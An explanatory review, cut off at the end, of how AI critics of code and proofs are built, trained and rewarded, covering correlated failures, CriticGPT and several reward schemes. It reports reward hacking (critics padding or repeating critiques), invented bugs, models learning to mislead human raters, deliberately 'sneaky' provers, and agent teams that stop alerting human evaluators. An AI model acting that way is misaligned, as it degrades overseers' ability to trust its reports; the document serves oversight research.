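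Some pairs of programs failed together much more often than the total suggests. In one pair, written by programmers in Virginia and California who had never met, the Virginia program failed on 323 inputs and the California program failed on every one of them too. If their failures had been independent, we would expect less than one such coincidence.

### The dispute

Algirdas Avizienis of UCLA, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment, arguing that its student programmers had followed no proper development method, that the task was small and that 200 tests were too few. In their own later experiment with six versions, the 82 faults that the teams removed before acceptance included only one identical pair.

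Knight and Leveson answered in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that counting identical faults is the wrong measure, because different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They found no test of independence in the published UCLA results. Their own programs failed on an average of 0.07% of inputs, a lower rate than in the UCLA experiments that published failure rates. They also pointed out that the UCLA specification prescribed many of the algorithms, which left the programmers less room to write different programs.

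Mark Joseph, one of the former students, objected that voting gives a wrong answer only if the failing versions make similar errors. Knight and Leveson replied that a system which can't produce a correct answer has failed anyway. That's fair for a missile interceptor, but the objection matters more for AI checkers. In a code review, two models that are wrong in different ways disagree, and the disagreement prompts someone to look. The 1,255 coincident failures may therefore overstate how often two programs would have agreed on something false. But Knight and Leveson also report that voting on each of the 241 results separately gave identical results. Two programs that get the same yes-or-no result wrong must give the same answer, so many of the coincident failures probably were false agreements.

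A larger experiment seems to have settled the narrow question in Knight and Leveson's favour. *An experimental evaluation of software redundancy as a strategy for improving reliability* (Eckhardt, Caglayan and colleagues, 1991) studied 20 versions of an aerospace program written by 60 programmers at four universities. According to Knight and Leveson, it also rejected independence. Knight co-wrote it, but so did John Kelly, one of the critics.

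Extra versions can still be useful when their failures aren't independent, and Knight and Leveson never said otherwise. Cai, Lyu and Vouk, in *An Experimental Evaluation on Reliability Features of N-Version Programming* (2005), had 34 student teams write a program for the same aerospace task. Only four versions failed in 100,000 tests, and on 57 inputs, two failed together. Based on the published failure counts, we would expect about 62 such inputs if failures were independent. The experiment therefore shows little correlation overall, though four failing programs are too few to conclude much.

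Cai and colleagues estimate that voting among three versions is 900 to 20,000 times as reliable as a single version. This looks too high because their calculation counts each coincident failure in only one group of three, but any two of the 34 versions appear together in 32 such groups. Correcting this in their simplest estimate reduces the gain from about 15,000 times to about 460 times.

Ron and colleagues repeated the 1986 experiment with 48 programs written by AI agents. Two or more programs failed together on 429 of a million inputs, compared with the expected 115. Having programs vote in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131, but one very unreliable program accounts for more than half of the 387, and the other 47 averaged about 173. The most common bug was in the test of whether three points fit inside a circle of a given size. Many programs calculated the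 circle that passes through all three points, which for a long, flat triangle is far larger than the smallest circle that contains them. Agents from several companies made this mistake, in all three programming languages, and a checker with the same misunderstanding would have approved their work.

### Some items are hard for everyone

Eckhardt and Lee (1985) showed in *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software* that people who never spoke to each other can make the same mistakes simply because some inputs are harder than others. They compare this to tossing two coins under varying conditions. Under one condition each coin lands tails 40% of the time, and under the other 60%. If both conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time overall, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%, even though neither coin affects the other.

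The effect can be much larger. Suppose one false claim in five is tricky and fools each model half the time, while the others fool nobody. Each model then has an error rate of 10%. Both are wrong on a quarter of the tricky claims, which is 5% of all claims, and ρ is about 0.44. In general, if θ is the chance that a randomly chosen model gets a given item wrong, and *p* is the average of θ, then for two models chosen at random

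$$FA = p^2 + \text{Var}(\theta)$$

Errors are independent on average only if every item is equally hard, which is rare. A fresh session doesn't remove this dependence, because it doesn't make a hard item easier.

### Adding more checkers

A team might run ten checkers instead of two. Suppose each checker misses 10% of faults and raises a false alarm on 5% of good changes, and someone investigates whenever at least one checker flags a problem. The table compares independent checkers with checkers that share a blind spot, which all miss the same 2% of faults but otherwise miss faults independently. False alarms are independent in both cases.

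| Checkers | All miss the fault (independent) | All miss the fault (shared blind spot) | Good changes with a false alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 10% | 5% |
| 2 | 1% | 2.7% | 9.8% |
| 3 | 0.1% | 2.1% | 14.3% |
| 4 | 0.01% | 2.0% | 18.5% |

With the shared blind spot, the second checker reduces misses substantially, the third reduces them a little further, and the fourth adds almost nothing except false alarms. Adding more checkers never brings the misses below 2%.

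Majority voting produces fewer false alarms, but adding voters can make it less accurate. On an item that more than half of the models get wrong, a larger panel is more likely to reach the wrong verdict. Eckhardt and Lee worked through several hypothetical distributions of difficulty. In one, reaching a failure rate below one in a billion took 17 software versions, compared with five under the formula that assumes independent failures. In another, reliability peaked at seven versions and fell as more were added.

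A standard formula gives a rough idea of what a panel is worth. If every pair of *n* voters has correlation ρ, their average vote is as noisy as that of

$$\frac{n}{1+(n-1)\rho}$$

independent voters. At ρ = 0.3, nine voters are worth about 2.6, and even an unlimited number would be worth only 3.3. Gorbett and colleagues cite a panel of nine AI judges that carried about two votes' worth of independent information.

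*A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (Nogueira, Pattabiraman and colleagues, 2026) measured how much of the benefit of voting is lost when programs fail together, using twelve mostly small or older models on 224 programming problems. Voting among three programs achieved 43% of the improvement expected if they failed independently, and voting among five achieved 44%. When one model wrote all the programs, the figures were 27% and 24%.

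Adding a different kind of check may be better than adding another checker of the same kind. *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software* (Littlewood and Miller, 1989) showed that versions developed by deliberately different methods fail together less often. In theory, they can fail together even less often than independent versions would, if the inputs that are hard for one method tend to be easy for the other. In that case, ρ is negative in the formula for false agreement.

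Running tests may not be a different enough method of checking. Knight and Leveson cite an experiment with eight versions of a program, in which even extensive testing was unlikely to find the faults that caused the correlated failures. They suspect that people who write tests overlook the same cases as people who write programs.

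## Training experiments: rewarding a critic by human judgment

Rewarding a critic for finding mistakes requires knowing which of its complaints are right and what it missed. Suppose a program contains a serious bug that the rater hasn't noticed. One critique explains the bug in terms of a library the rater has never used, and another suggests a clearer name for a variable. The rater can confirm only the suggestion about the name and may well prefer that critique. Training would then make the critic more likely to comment on names. If both critiques miss the bug, the rater has no reason to mark either down for it.

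Rewarding only the critic's final verdict avoids this, but leaves the complaints unchecked. *Reward Modeling from Natural Language Human Feedback* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) studied models that compare two answers, write a critique and pick the better answer, so a pure guess is right half the time. When Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro picked the right answer, its critique was still flawed in 26% of cases. *RTLReviewBench* (Mahmud, 2026) found a similar problem when 12 models reviewed chip designs. Llama 3.3 70B, the least accurate of them, flagged 74% of the faulty designs but named the real fault in only 41%. When the best reviewers flagged a faulty design, they almost always named the real fault, so this is mainly a problem with weaker models or models early in their training.

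### Learning to criticise by imitation

OpenAI's first large attempt was *Self-critiquing models for assisting human evaluators* (Saunders, Yeh and colleagues, 2022), which trained models to imitate critiques that people had written of short summaries and used no reinforcement learning. Other people then looked for flaws in summaries, either alone or with eight suggestions from the model, and found about 50% more with the suggestions. In model-written summaries, they found at least one flaw 78% of the time with the suggestions and 54% without, and the average rating they gave fell from 5.6 to 4.9 out of 7 when they had the suggestions.

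People may report more flaws with a model's help simply because they accept whatever it suggests, even if the flaws aren't real. Saunders and colleagues therefore asked some writers to produce misleading summaries, each with a flaw that was hard to detect, and to record the flaw. Other people found these flaws 45% of the time with the model's help and 27% without it. The writers also judged whether the critiques were valid, and accepted 71% of those from people with help and 73% of those from people without. The extra critiques therefore seem to have been about as accurate as the rest, though many concerned minor points.

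A critic trained to imitate people is unlikely to find faults that those people would have missed. Reinforcement learning removes this limit, but it can also teach the critic to make complaints that score well for the wrong reasons.

### Planting the bug first

McAleese and colleagues added reinforcement learning two years later, when they trained CriticGPT from a GPT-4 model. They started with ChatGPT's answers to programming requests. Contractors inserted a subtle bug into many of these answers, then described the bug as if they had just caught it in a review.

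In one example, a function is supposed to return *n* empty lists. The original code, `[[] for _ in range(n)]`, creates *n* separate lists. The contractor changes it to `[[]] * n`, which repeats a single list *n* times. Both versions look the same when printed, but in the second, adding an item to any of the lists adds it to all of them.

The contractors also ran an existing AI critic on the altered code. If it caught the bug in all three attempts, they were supposed to plant a harder one. McAleese and colleagues didn't enforce the rule strictly, but say it made the bugs noticeably subtler.

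The same contractor then compared three model-written critiques with their own description of the bug. They scored each from 1 to 7 on questions such as whether it caught the planted bug, whether it missed other serious problems, and whether it contained a nitpick or a made-up problem. They also gave each an overall score, and the reward model used to train CriticGPT learned from the resulting rankings.

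Planting a bug solves much of the labelling problem because the contractor knows at least one bug that a good critique must mention, and so won't be persuaded by the confident tone of a critique that misses it. Contractors agreed with each other much more often about whether a critique had caught the planted bug than about whether it was complete or contained nitpicks. Planting a bug also guarantees that there is something to find, whereas many ordinary answers have no serious bug.

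Critics trained only on unaltered code did much worse, at least by GPT-4's grading. McAleese and colleagues suspect that the raters' disagreements about unaltered code produced a worse reward model. The unaltered code presumably also had fewer bugs to learn from.

A known answer seems to help AI judges too. When Wang and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro directly whether a critique was right, its answers matched their own labels 73% of the time. When it instead compared the critique's main points with those of a human critique, agreement with the labels rose to 92%. The smaller GPT-5 mini improved even more, from 49% to 86%. They tested only 49 examples.

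However, knowing the planted bug doesn't help a contractor judge the critic's other complaints. If a critique catches the bug and lists two more problems, the contractor still has to work out whether those are real. The method therefore measures recall on planted bugs fairly well, but measures precision much less reliably.

### How planted bugs differ from natural ones

CriticGPT's developers tested it on planted bugs and on natural errors, which were mistakes in ChatGPT's code that an earlier rater had noticed and described. The planted bugs were more severe on average and harder for people to find. This is partly because the contractors who planted them tried to make them subtle, and partly because the natural set leaves out every error the earlier raters missed, where a critic would be most useful.

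Without the search procedure described below, CriticGPT also learned from training on planted bugs to leave out many types of error that were rare among those bugs.

Bugs inserted on purpose can also be too easy to find. On 42 chip designs, Mahmud compared real bugs from AI-written code with artificial ones, each made by a single small change such as a swapped operator. The 12 models together missed 28 of 504 real bugs but only 9 of 504 artificial ones. Developers who test a critic only on artificial bugs could therefore overestimate its recall. CriticGPT's contractors tried to avoid this by testing their bugs on a critic first, but a bug that is hard to find can still be unlike the mistakes a model makes by itself.

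McAleese and colleagues suggested that models could learn to plant more natural bugs. *BugPilot* (2025) compares two ways of getting a coding agent to produce bugs. When instructed to insert a bug, the agent, which used Claude Sonnet 4, produced bugs that lacked variety and were far simpler than real ones. When it broke something by accident while adding a feature, the bugs were harder for other models to fix. Accidental bugs are probably better training data, but they lack one advantage of CriticGPT's method, in which the person who planted a bug could explain it.

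### Searching for a longer critique

Reinforcement learning made CriticGPT rather cautious about reporting problems. More of the problems it reported were real, but on naturally occurring errors its critiques could be less complete than those of ordinary ChatGPT, which had received more training. McAleese and colleagues therefore also used the reward model to choose among many critiques of the same code.

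Their procedure, Force Sampling Beam Search, makes the critic begin quoting a passage of the answer, so that it has to comment on something, and samples four continuations. It keeps the two that the reward model scores highest, forces a new quotation in each, and samples four continuations of both. After four rounds there are 4 + 3 × 8 = 28 critiques to choose from. The search returns the one with the highest value of

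`rm_score + LENGTH_MODIFIER * num_highlights`

Here `rm_score` is the reward model's score, `num_highlights` is the number of quoted passages, and `LENGTH_MODIFIER` is a bonus per passage that the developers set. Suppose, hypothetically, that a critique quoting two passages has an `rm_score` of 1.0 and one quoting five has an `rm_score` of 0.4. The longer critique ranks higher if the bonus is above 0.2, because the total bonus for its three extra passages is then more than the 0.6 difference in `rm_score`.

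A larger bonus gives more complete critiques but also more nitpicks and invented problems. The developers tried four settings, which averaged two to five comments, and used the one that averaged four comments for their main results. They didn't know which setting would be best for training ChatGPT, because finding out would have required collecting a separate set of training data for each, which was too expensive.

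### What CriticGPT found

The most quoted result is that contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques in 63% of cases on natural errors. The paper's abstract presents this as a comparison with human critiques, while OpenAI's *Finding GPT‑4’s mistakes with GPT‑4* (2024), the company's announcement, presents it as a comparison with ChatGPT's. Both are correct, because the two comparisons happened to give almost the same number:

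| Comparison on natural errors | How often contractors preferred the first |
|---|---|
| CriticGPT vs. a person alone | 62.8% |
| CriticGPT vs. ChatGPT | 62.7% |
| A person with CriticGPT vs. a person alone | 60.4% |

Ties count as half, so 50% would mean no preference. The contractors didn't know who or what had written a critique and never rated their own. The paper gives 69% confidence intervals, which are narrower than the usual 95% ones. A 95% interval for the first row would run from roughly 58% to 67%. So the preference is real but moderate, and some of it may reflect style.

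Contractors preferred CriticGPT's critiques of planted bugs to human ones more than 80% of the time, and CriticGPT caught many more of the bugs. The human reviewers reported a median of five years' experience with Python, spent a median of about 50 minutes on each critique, and could run the code. McAleese and colleagues think the reviewers did worse mainly because they wrote fewer comments, and partly because they didn't always know the libraries involved. They add that some people could surely beat the models. The test should have put the models at a disadvantage, though, because the contractors had tried to pick bugs that an AI critic sometimes missed.

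Ordinary ChatGPT also caught many more planted bugs than the human reviewers did, so special training explains only part of CriticGPT's lead over people. Still, by a rough extrapolation, a critic without the special training would have needed about 30 times as much computation in its initial training to catch as many planted bugs as CriticGPT.

CriticGPT also found problems in data that people had already approved. McAleese and colleagues ran it, without the search, on a large set of ChatGPT training examples that a first rater had called flawless. Most of these weren't about code. Whenever CriticGPT reported a problem, another person reviewed the answer alongside the critique. In 24% of these cases, the reviewer thought the problem substantially lowered the answer's rating. When people re-rated "flawless" answers without critiques, they gave similarly low ratings only 6% of the time.

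CriticGPT probably did find many bad labels, but the comparison between 24% and 6% mixes two effects. CriticGPT had picked out the more suspicious answers, and reading its critique may also have led some reviewers to give a lower rating. In about three quarters of the cases where it reported a problem, the reviewer thought the problem was minor or not real.

In the human-plus-critic teams, contractors started with CriticGPT's critique and could edit it freely. They often left comments unchanged or deleted them, but seldom added any. The teams' critiques were much more complete than those of people working alone and about as complete as those of CriticGPT alone. They contained fewer nitpicks and invented problems than CriticGPT's, but more than those of people alone.

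These results matter for training ChatGPT only if finding more problems leads raters to better verdicts. McAleese and colleagues also tested this, using pairs of solutions to hard programming problems in which one solution passed the tests and the other failed. Contractors had 20 minutes to say which was which and couldn't run the code. Critiques gave them no significant help. The researchers had sampled ChatGPT many times to get these solutions, but the critic had only one attempt at finding the bug. It was also an early version without the search. A later critic might have done better, but this is still the paper's most direct test of whether critiques improve people's verdicts.

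### When complaining pays

Wang and colleagues rewarded a model for recall, the share of the points in a human critique that the model's own critique also covered. The model then wrote too many complaints, which raised its reward but worsened its benchmark results.

The researchers switched to F1, a score that combines recall with precision, so that the critic also lost reward for complaints that weren't in the human critique. After longer training, the critic began to repeat identical critiques, and the reward rose again while its choices got worse. The researchers then told the scoring model to check for repetition first. Each fix worked against a trick they had already seen, but it's hard to predict the next one.

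The scoring rule in Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *EnGRICH*, has a different gap. Because human critiques are expensive, they use 12,000 examples that have them and 48,000 that don't. A helper model learns from the human critiques to list the key points that a good critique should cover. It then counts how many of these points the critic gets right (*m*), leaves out (*u*) or gets wrong (*e*), and the score is

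$$\frac{2m}{2m+u+2e}$$

With four key points, a critic that gets three right scores 0.86 if it leaves out the fourth and 0.75 if it gets the fourth wrong, so a mistake lowers the score more than an omission. But the formula has no term for an invented complaint about something that isn't on the list, so such a complaint lowers the score only if it leads the critic to pick the wrong answer.

CriticGPT's main defence against spurious complaints was a reward model that learned from contractors' overall judgments of critiques rather than from the number of complaints. Contractors had instructions to prefer critiques that were accurate, complete and concise and that avoided nitpicks. This worked to some extent, since CriticGPT produced fewer nitpicks and invented problems than ChatGPT did. The search weakens this defence because it adds the same bonus for every quoted passage, whether or not the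 comment on it is true, so only the reward model's score can stop a false comment from getting through.

McAleese and colleagues write that the absolute rate of nitpicks and invented bugs was "still quite high". In the "/safedir" example, CriticGPT found the real security hole but also objected that the function opened files only for reading, although the user had never asked to write to them. The researchers acknowledge that it overstated some of the issues. They also say that at least one of its comments in another published sample, about encryption, describes a bug that doesn't exist.

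The two main test sets also contained only code with known bugs, so they don't show how often CriticGPT would complain about correct code.

### When sounding right pays

A critic whose reward depends on human approval can also learn to sound convincing. The best-known evidence for this is disputed, and it comes from models that answer questions and write programs, not from critics. In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) trained a model to answer questions about long stories and argue for its answers, with rewards set by a model of what users prefer. Training barely improved the answers, but people with three minutes to check them accepted 70% of the wrong ones, up from 47% before training.

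*Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, a review by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll in ICLR Blogposts, found serious flaws in this experiment. The reward model never saw the story, so it could only judge how plausible an argument sounded. The model in training saw such a short piece of the story that it usually couldn't have worked out the answer. When the reviewers gave both models the full story and also used a newer model that reasoned before answering, accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training.

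They reran only this one setting and didn't repeat the test with people. They also accept that rewarding human approval gives a model an incentive to mislead. But the original numbers are poor evidence of how strong that effect is in ordinary training. The corrected experiment is more useful because it suggests a model can learn to be right when the judge has enough information to tell whether it is.

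Planting bugs gives CriticGPT's judges some of that information. A contractor who knows the bug can't easily mistake a critique that misses it for one that finds it, but may have to judge any other complaint by how plausible it sounds. A false complaint that convinces the contractor counts as real, which lowers the measured rate of invented problems. Saunders and colleagues had already warned that a misleading critique of good work may look the same as a good critique of poor work.

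A person who filters the critic's comments can remove only the false ones they recognise. OpenAI said in its announcement that trainers sometimes made labelling mistakes after seeing problems the critic had invented. When code can be run, a reward based on the result doesn't depend on whether the critic's complaint persuades anyone.

### OpenAI's later verdict

In June 2024, OpenAI said it was beginning to bring models like CriticGPT into the process people use to rate ChatGPT's answers. Eighteen months later, Trębacz, who had co-written the CriticGPT paper and devised its search procedure, wrote with colleagues that CriticGPT had been designed for simpler tasks and "wasn't suitable for deployment in practice".

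The training data explains much of the problem. The altered answers averaged about 400 tokens (words or pieces of words), and CriticGPT couldn't open other files or explore a codebase. A reviewer of real changes often has to check how a few new lines affect code elsewhere. CriticGPT's Codex successor can do this. Trębacz and colleagues judged CriticGPT as a tool for reviewing real changes, so their verdict doesn't show whether it was useful for its original purpose of helping people rate short answers.

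## Training experiments: rewarding a critic by results

Developers can also reward a critic based on what happens when the code runs. But a failed test shows only that something is wrong, not whether the critic explained the problem correctly or found every fault. Researchers have tried several ways of turning results into rewards, and each fails to penalize a different kind of bad critique.

### Rewarding a successful repair

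Xie, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Teaching Language Models to Critique via Reinforcement Learning*, trained a critic by rewarding it based on the results of its advice. In their method, called CTRL, a generator drafts a solution to a programming problem, the critic comments on the draft without running it, and the generator revises it. The critic gets a reward of 1 if the revised program passes all the tests and 0 if it doesn't. Both models started as the open model Qwen2.5-Coder, but training changed only the critic.

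This signal is noisy, because a good critique earns nothing if the generator botches the revision. CTRL therefore samples several critiques of the same draft and compares their rewards. If critique *i* gets reward $R_i$, and the rewards in its group have mean μ and standard deviation σ, its *advantage* is

$$A_i = \frac{R_i-\mu}{\sigma}$$

Training makes critiques with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative one less likely. If two of eight critiques lead to a working program, those two get an advantage of about +1.73 and the other six about −0.58. If all eight succeed or all eight fail, the critic learns nothing from that draft.

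Before this stage, the critic had learned from examples. A model wrote critiques with the test results in front of it, and the critic learned to produce similar critiques without seeing the results. On CodeContests, a set of hard competition problems, one round of review gave these results (all as percentages of all problems):

| Feedback | Correct at the end | Wrong drafts repaired | Correct drafts broken |
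|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.88 | – | – |
| Untrained critic | 8.36 | 2.30 | 1.82 |
| Critic trained on examples only | 8.36 | 3.52 | 3.03 |
| CTRL | 11.76 | 4.73 | 0.85 |
| Untrained critic that sees test results | 11.76 | 3.88 | 0.00 |

The trained critic did as well without test results as the untrained critic did with them. Much of the gain from reinforcement learning came from breaking fewer correct drafts. Of the 7.88% of drafts that were correct to begin with, the critic trained on examples alone broke about 38%, while CTRL, the critic trained with reinforcement learning, broke about 11%.

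Breaking correct programs matters even more when a team repeats the review. If each round repairs a share *a* of the wrong programs and breaks a share *b* of the correct ones, the share of correct programs approaches *a*/(*a* + *b*) with more rounds. This limit is about 9% for the critic trained on examples only, hardly better than no review, and about 32% for CTRL. If its rates had stayed constant, CTRL would have reached 22% after five rounds. It reached 16.24%, presumably because the problems still unsolved after the first round were harder.

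The critic also helped a stronger generator, though less consistently. When it reviewed GPT-4o's drafts, the share of correct CodeContests solutions rose from 20.6% to 23.0% in one round. On another benchmark, LiveCodeBench, its reviews raised GPT-4o's score from 32.3% to 33.4%, less than reviews by the untrained Qwen critic (35.4%) or by GPT-4o itself (34.8%).

CTRL's reward also doesn't require the critic to identify the fault. Revisions made with the critic's advice resembled the original drafts less than revisions made after self-critique did, so the critic may sometimes have been rewarded for suggesting a different solution. A different solution is fine for someone who just wants a working program, but it is less useful to a developer who wants to know what is wrong with a pull request.

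### Rewarding agreement with the tests

A more direct method is to ask the critic whether the program will pass, then run the program. *CodeRL* (2022) used an early critic of this kind, which predicted whether a program would fail to compile, crash, fail a test or pass. Learning to judge code can also help a model write it. *Critique-Coder* (2025) mixed rewards for correct verdicts into the training of a small generator, which then scored 59.0 on a later version of LiveCodeBench, 2.4 points more than with ordinary reinforcement learning. Training on verdicts alone gave worse results than ordinary reinforcement learning.

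Cao and He (2026), in *ExecuCritic*, train a generator and a critic together. The generator writes eight programs for each task, and the tests sort them into passes and failures. The critic writes a short diagnosis of each program and then gives a probability that it passes. Strictly speaking, the critic gets a training loss to minimise, not a reward. The loss has three parts:

$$-\log P(\text{actual result}) + \beta\,\max\bigl(0,\; m-(s_{\text{pass}}-s_{\text{fail}})\bigr) - \gamma\log P(\text{actual failure type})$$

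Here *s* is the critic's score for a program. The first part penalises wrong verdicts. The second applies to pairs of a passing and a failing program, and penalises the critic unless it scores the passing one higher by at least a margin *m*. The third applies only to failures and trains the critic to name the type, such as a crash or a timeout. (β and γ set the weights.)

Cao and He also use the critic's scores to train the generator, but adjust their influence according to how well they match the test results. The generator's advantage for program *i* is

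$$\tilde A_i = A_i + \alpha\,\rho\,S_i$$

where $A_i$ is the usual advantage from the tests, $S_i$ is the critic's score, standardised in the same way, and α is fixed at 0.5. The factor ρ is the rank correlation between the critic's scores and the test results for these eight programs, so it is unrelated to the error correlation between two models.

In a smaller example, the first two of four programs pass. If the critic scores the four 0.9, 0.6, 0.4 and 0.1, then ρ is about 0.89, and the advantages change from +1, +1, −1, −1 to about +1.61, +1.15, −1.15, −1.61. If the critic's scores are unrelated to the results, ρ is near zero and the generator learns almost entirely from the tests. If the critic tends to rank failing programs above passing ones, ρ is negative and the formula reverses the effect of its scores.

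The formula therefore treats the first passing program as better than the second, although their test results are the same. A critic that agrees with the tests can separate passes from failures, but it may still be wrong about which of two passing programs is better. If all eight programs fail, the correlation can't be calculated, so the critic can't contribute in a case where the tests also give the generator no guidance.

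The method seems to work in practice. With the open model Qwen3-8B, the average pass rate on six benchmarks was 44.9% after ordinary reinforcement learning and 48.3% with ExecuCritic. Removing the critic's term from the generator's training lowered ExecuCritic's average to 45.2%, and trusting the critic fully from the start, with ρ fixed at 1, gave 46.0%. Some of the gain came after training, when the critic ranked candidate programs and commented on failed ones. With one round of this refinement instead of three, the average was 46.9%.

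The critic remained fairly weak. It ranked a working program above a failing one about 73% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Cao and He also report a rank correlation of 0.71 between its scores and the test results, which is too high to be consistent with 73% if both figures describe the same programs. Even a weak critic can save work by helping to choose which programs to test first. On real software repair tasks, test runs per solved task fell from 18.6 to 10.7.

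### Checking the checker's complaints

A mathematical proof written in ordinary language cannot be checked by running it, so in *DeepSeekMath-V2* (Shao, Luo and colleagues, 2025) experts scored AI-written proofs as 1 (complete and rigorous), 0.5 (sound, with minor errors or gaps) or 0 (fatally flawed). The researchers trained a checker, which they call a verifier, to list a proof's faults and then predict this score. Its reward was 1 − |*s′* − *s*|, where *s* is the experts' score and *s′* is the verifier's prediction.

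The problem is that a verifier could give a flawed proof the right score, support it with invented faults and still earn the full reward. So experts also rated the verifier's critiques, and the researchers trained a second model, the *meta-verifier*, to predict those ratings. It judges whether the reported faults exist and whether they justify the score. The verifier's reward became

$$R_V = R_{\text{format}} \times R_{\text{score}} \times R_{\text{meta}}$$

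where $R_{\text{format}}$ is 1 if the answer has the required layout and 0 otherwise, and $R_{\text{score}}$ is the reward for the predicted score. Because the terms multiply, a correct score based entirely on invented faults earns nothing if the meta-verifier notices.

The average quality of the critiques rose from 0.85 to 0.96, with no loss of accuracy in the scores. However, the meta-verifier that measured this quality had also been used to reward the verifier during training, so the rise may overstate the real improvement.

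The finished system is better evidence that the checking was useful. Shao and colleagues used the verifier to train a generator, which also learned to check its own proofs. Human experts judged that the system solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad. They gave it 118 of 120 points on the 2024 Putnam, an American competition for undergraduates where the best human score was 90. These results required a lot of computation, because the system kept up to 64 candidate proofs of each problem and checked each one 64 times. They also don't show how much the meta-verifier contributed.

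Confirming a reported fault is easier than finding one, and Shao and colleagues used this to replace human labelling in the last two rounds of training. The verifier examined each new proof many times, and the meta-verifier checked the faults it reported. If enough of the critiques that gave the lowest score held up, the proof got that score. If no check turned up a genuine fault, the proof got a perfect score of 1. The researchers found that these labels agreed well with expert judgments. But if the verifier misses a certain kind of fault every time, proofs with that fault are labelled perfect, and the next verifier learns to accept them.

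### What each reward pays for the same mistake

Suppose a function should average a student's marks, skip missing ones and return 0 if there are none. A generator writes:

`marks = [m for m in marks if m]`

`return sum(marks) / len(marks)`

The first line removes missing marks but also removes zeros, so a student with marks of 0 and 10 gets an average of 10 instead of 5. The second line crashes if no marks remain. A critic might also invent a fault, such as a crash on decimal marks like 7.5.

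The table shows the approximate rewards for five critiques if the tests cover both real faults and the generator repairs only what the critic mentions. In the middle column, 1 means a correct verdict. In the last column, a failing program counts as a proof with a score of 0, and the meta-verifier is assumed to make no mistakes.

| The critic reports | CTRL: successful repair | ExecuCritic: correct verdict | DeepSeekMath-V2: correct score, real faults |
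|---|---|---|---|
| Both real faults | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Only the lost zeros | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Both real faults and the invented one | 1 or 0 | 1 | about 0.5 |
| Only the invented fault | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| No faults | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Only CTRL penalises the critic for missing the crash. The other two methods don't, as long as the critic finds enough to justify rejecting the program. DeepSeekMath-V2's reward is the only one that reliably penalises the extra invented fault. Under CTRL, whether the critic is penalised for it depends on how the generator responds. If the generator adds a harmless check for decimals, the critic still gets a reward of 1. If it rounds every mark to a whole number, the tests fail and the critic gets 0.

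ExecuCritic's failure types help less than one might expect, because a critic can name the right type of failure but explain it wrongly. A critic that reports only the invented fault has still predicted a crash, so it gets credit if the test log records the real crash on an empty list.

The ranking changes if the original program is correct. CTRL then gives the full reward for an invented fault as long as the generator's "repair" does no harm, whereas the other two methods penalise the critic for rejecting good code. A developer could multiply CTRL's reward by a meta-verifier's score to discourage both missed and invented faults, though the meta-verifier's mistakes would then also affect the critic's training.

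### Rewarding opponents

The idea of rewarding models for exposing each other's mistakes predates these experiments. In *AI safety via debate* (2018), Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed that two models argue for different answers in front of a human judge. Only one can win, so each has a reason to point out the other's false claims and to rebut false accusations. They hoped that defending a lie would be harder than refuting one. In a small test with images of handwritten digits, a judge that could see only six pixels was right 59.4% of the time when the pixels were random, and 88.9% when two opposing debaters chose them.

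Later experiments tested debate between language models. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan and colleagues had the models argue about a text that the judges couldn't read. Debate raised human judges' accuracy from 60% to 88% and model judges' from 48% to 76%. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* (2024), by Kenton and colleagues, covered more kinds of question. Debate beat letting the judge answer directly when the debaters had a text that the judge lacked, but the results were mixed when the judge had the same information as the debaters. Code review is probably closer to the second case, because an AI reviewer can usually read the same code as the generator.

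In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs* (2024), Kirchner and colleagues trained a large model on school mathematics in two roles. It earned rewards as a "helpful" prover for correct solutions that convinced a small verifier, and as a "sneaky" prover for wrong solutions that convinced it. The verifier learned to tell correct solutions from wrong ones and became harder to fool. People with little time also got better at checking the helpful prover's solutions, but worse at spotting errors in the sneaky prover's. The sneaky prover does the same job as the contractors who planted bugs for CriticGPT, and it can keep producing harder errors as the verifier improves. The method still needs problems with known answers, because the rewards depend on whether each solution is correct.

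### Rewarding the whole team

Zarov, Course and colleagues (2026), in *Avalon-M1*, don't reward critics separately at all. One copy of their model acts as the chief executive of a small organisation and can hire up to eight other copies, which work in parallel and exchange messages. The team's reward is the sum of everything its members earn on the task:

$$R = \sum_{k}\sum_{t} r_{k,t}$$

where $r_{k,t}$ is what agent *k* earns at step *t*. Training then gives every agent's output the same advantage, whatever that agent contributed.

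Agents reviewed their teammates' work more often as training went on, though nobody told them to. The share of teams with at least one peer review rose from 40% to 67%, according to an AI judge that read their messages. The share of hires with job titles such as verifier or critic rose from 13% to 26%. Teams also increasingly let one agent write most of the code while others tested and reviewed it.

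This suggests that review was correlated with success, but not that review caused it. If a reviewer raises a false alarm and the team succeeds anyway, training reinforces the false alarm along with everything else the team did. Penalties for hiring too few agents also pushed the teams to find work for their members, and reviewing may be an easy job to assign.

The effect of teams on performance was mixed too. On a set of hard mathematical proofs, the trained model scored 23.8% alone and 39.0% with eight hires. On Terminal-Bench, which tests work on the command line, its score fell from 48.3% to 41.6%. Across the benchmarks where teams did better, a single agent that had to produce as much text as the whole team achieved about four fifths of the gain. Much of the benefit therefore came from producing more text, though the teams needed only about a third of the time.

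As the teams did more internal review, they became less likely to tell people about problems. In one test, other agents pressed the team to join a cyberattack. The team's agents refused throughout training, but the share of runs in which one of them alerted the human evaluators fell from 77% to 0%. Reports also almost disappeared in a scenario about taking control from humans. In a third scenario, about an unsafe product, they fell and then partly recovered. Zarov and colleagues suspect that reporting fell because training never rewarded it, but they haven't tested that explanation. A company that relies on such a team to check itself may not hear about the problems the team finds.

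### Learning from a stronger critic instead

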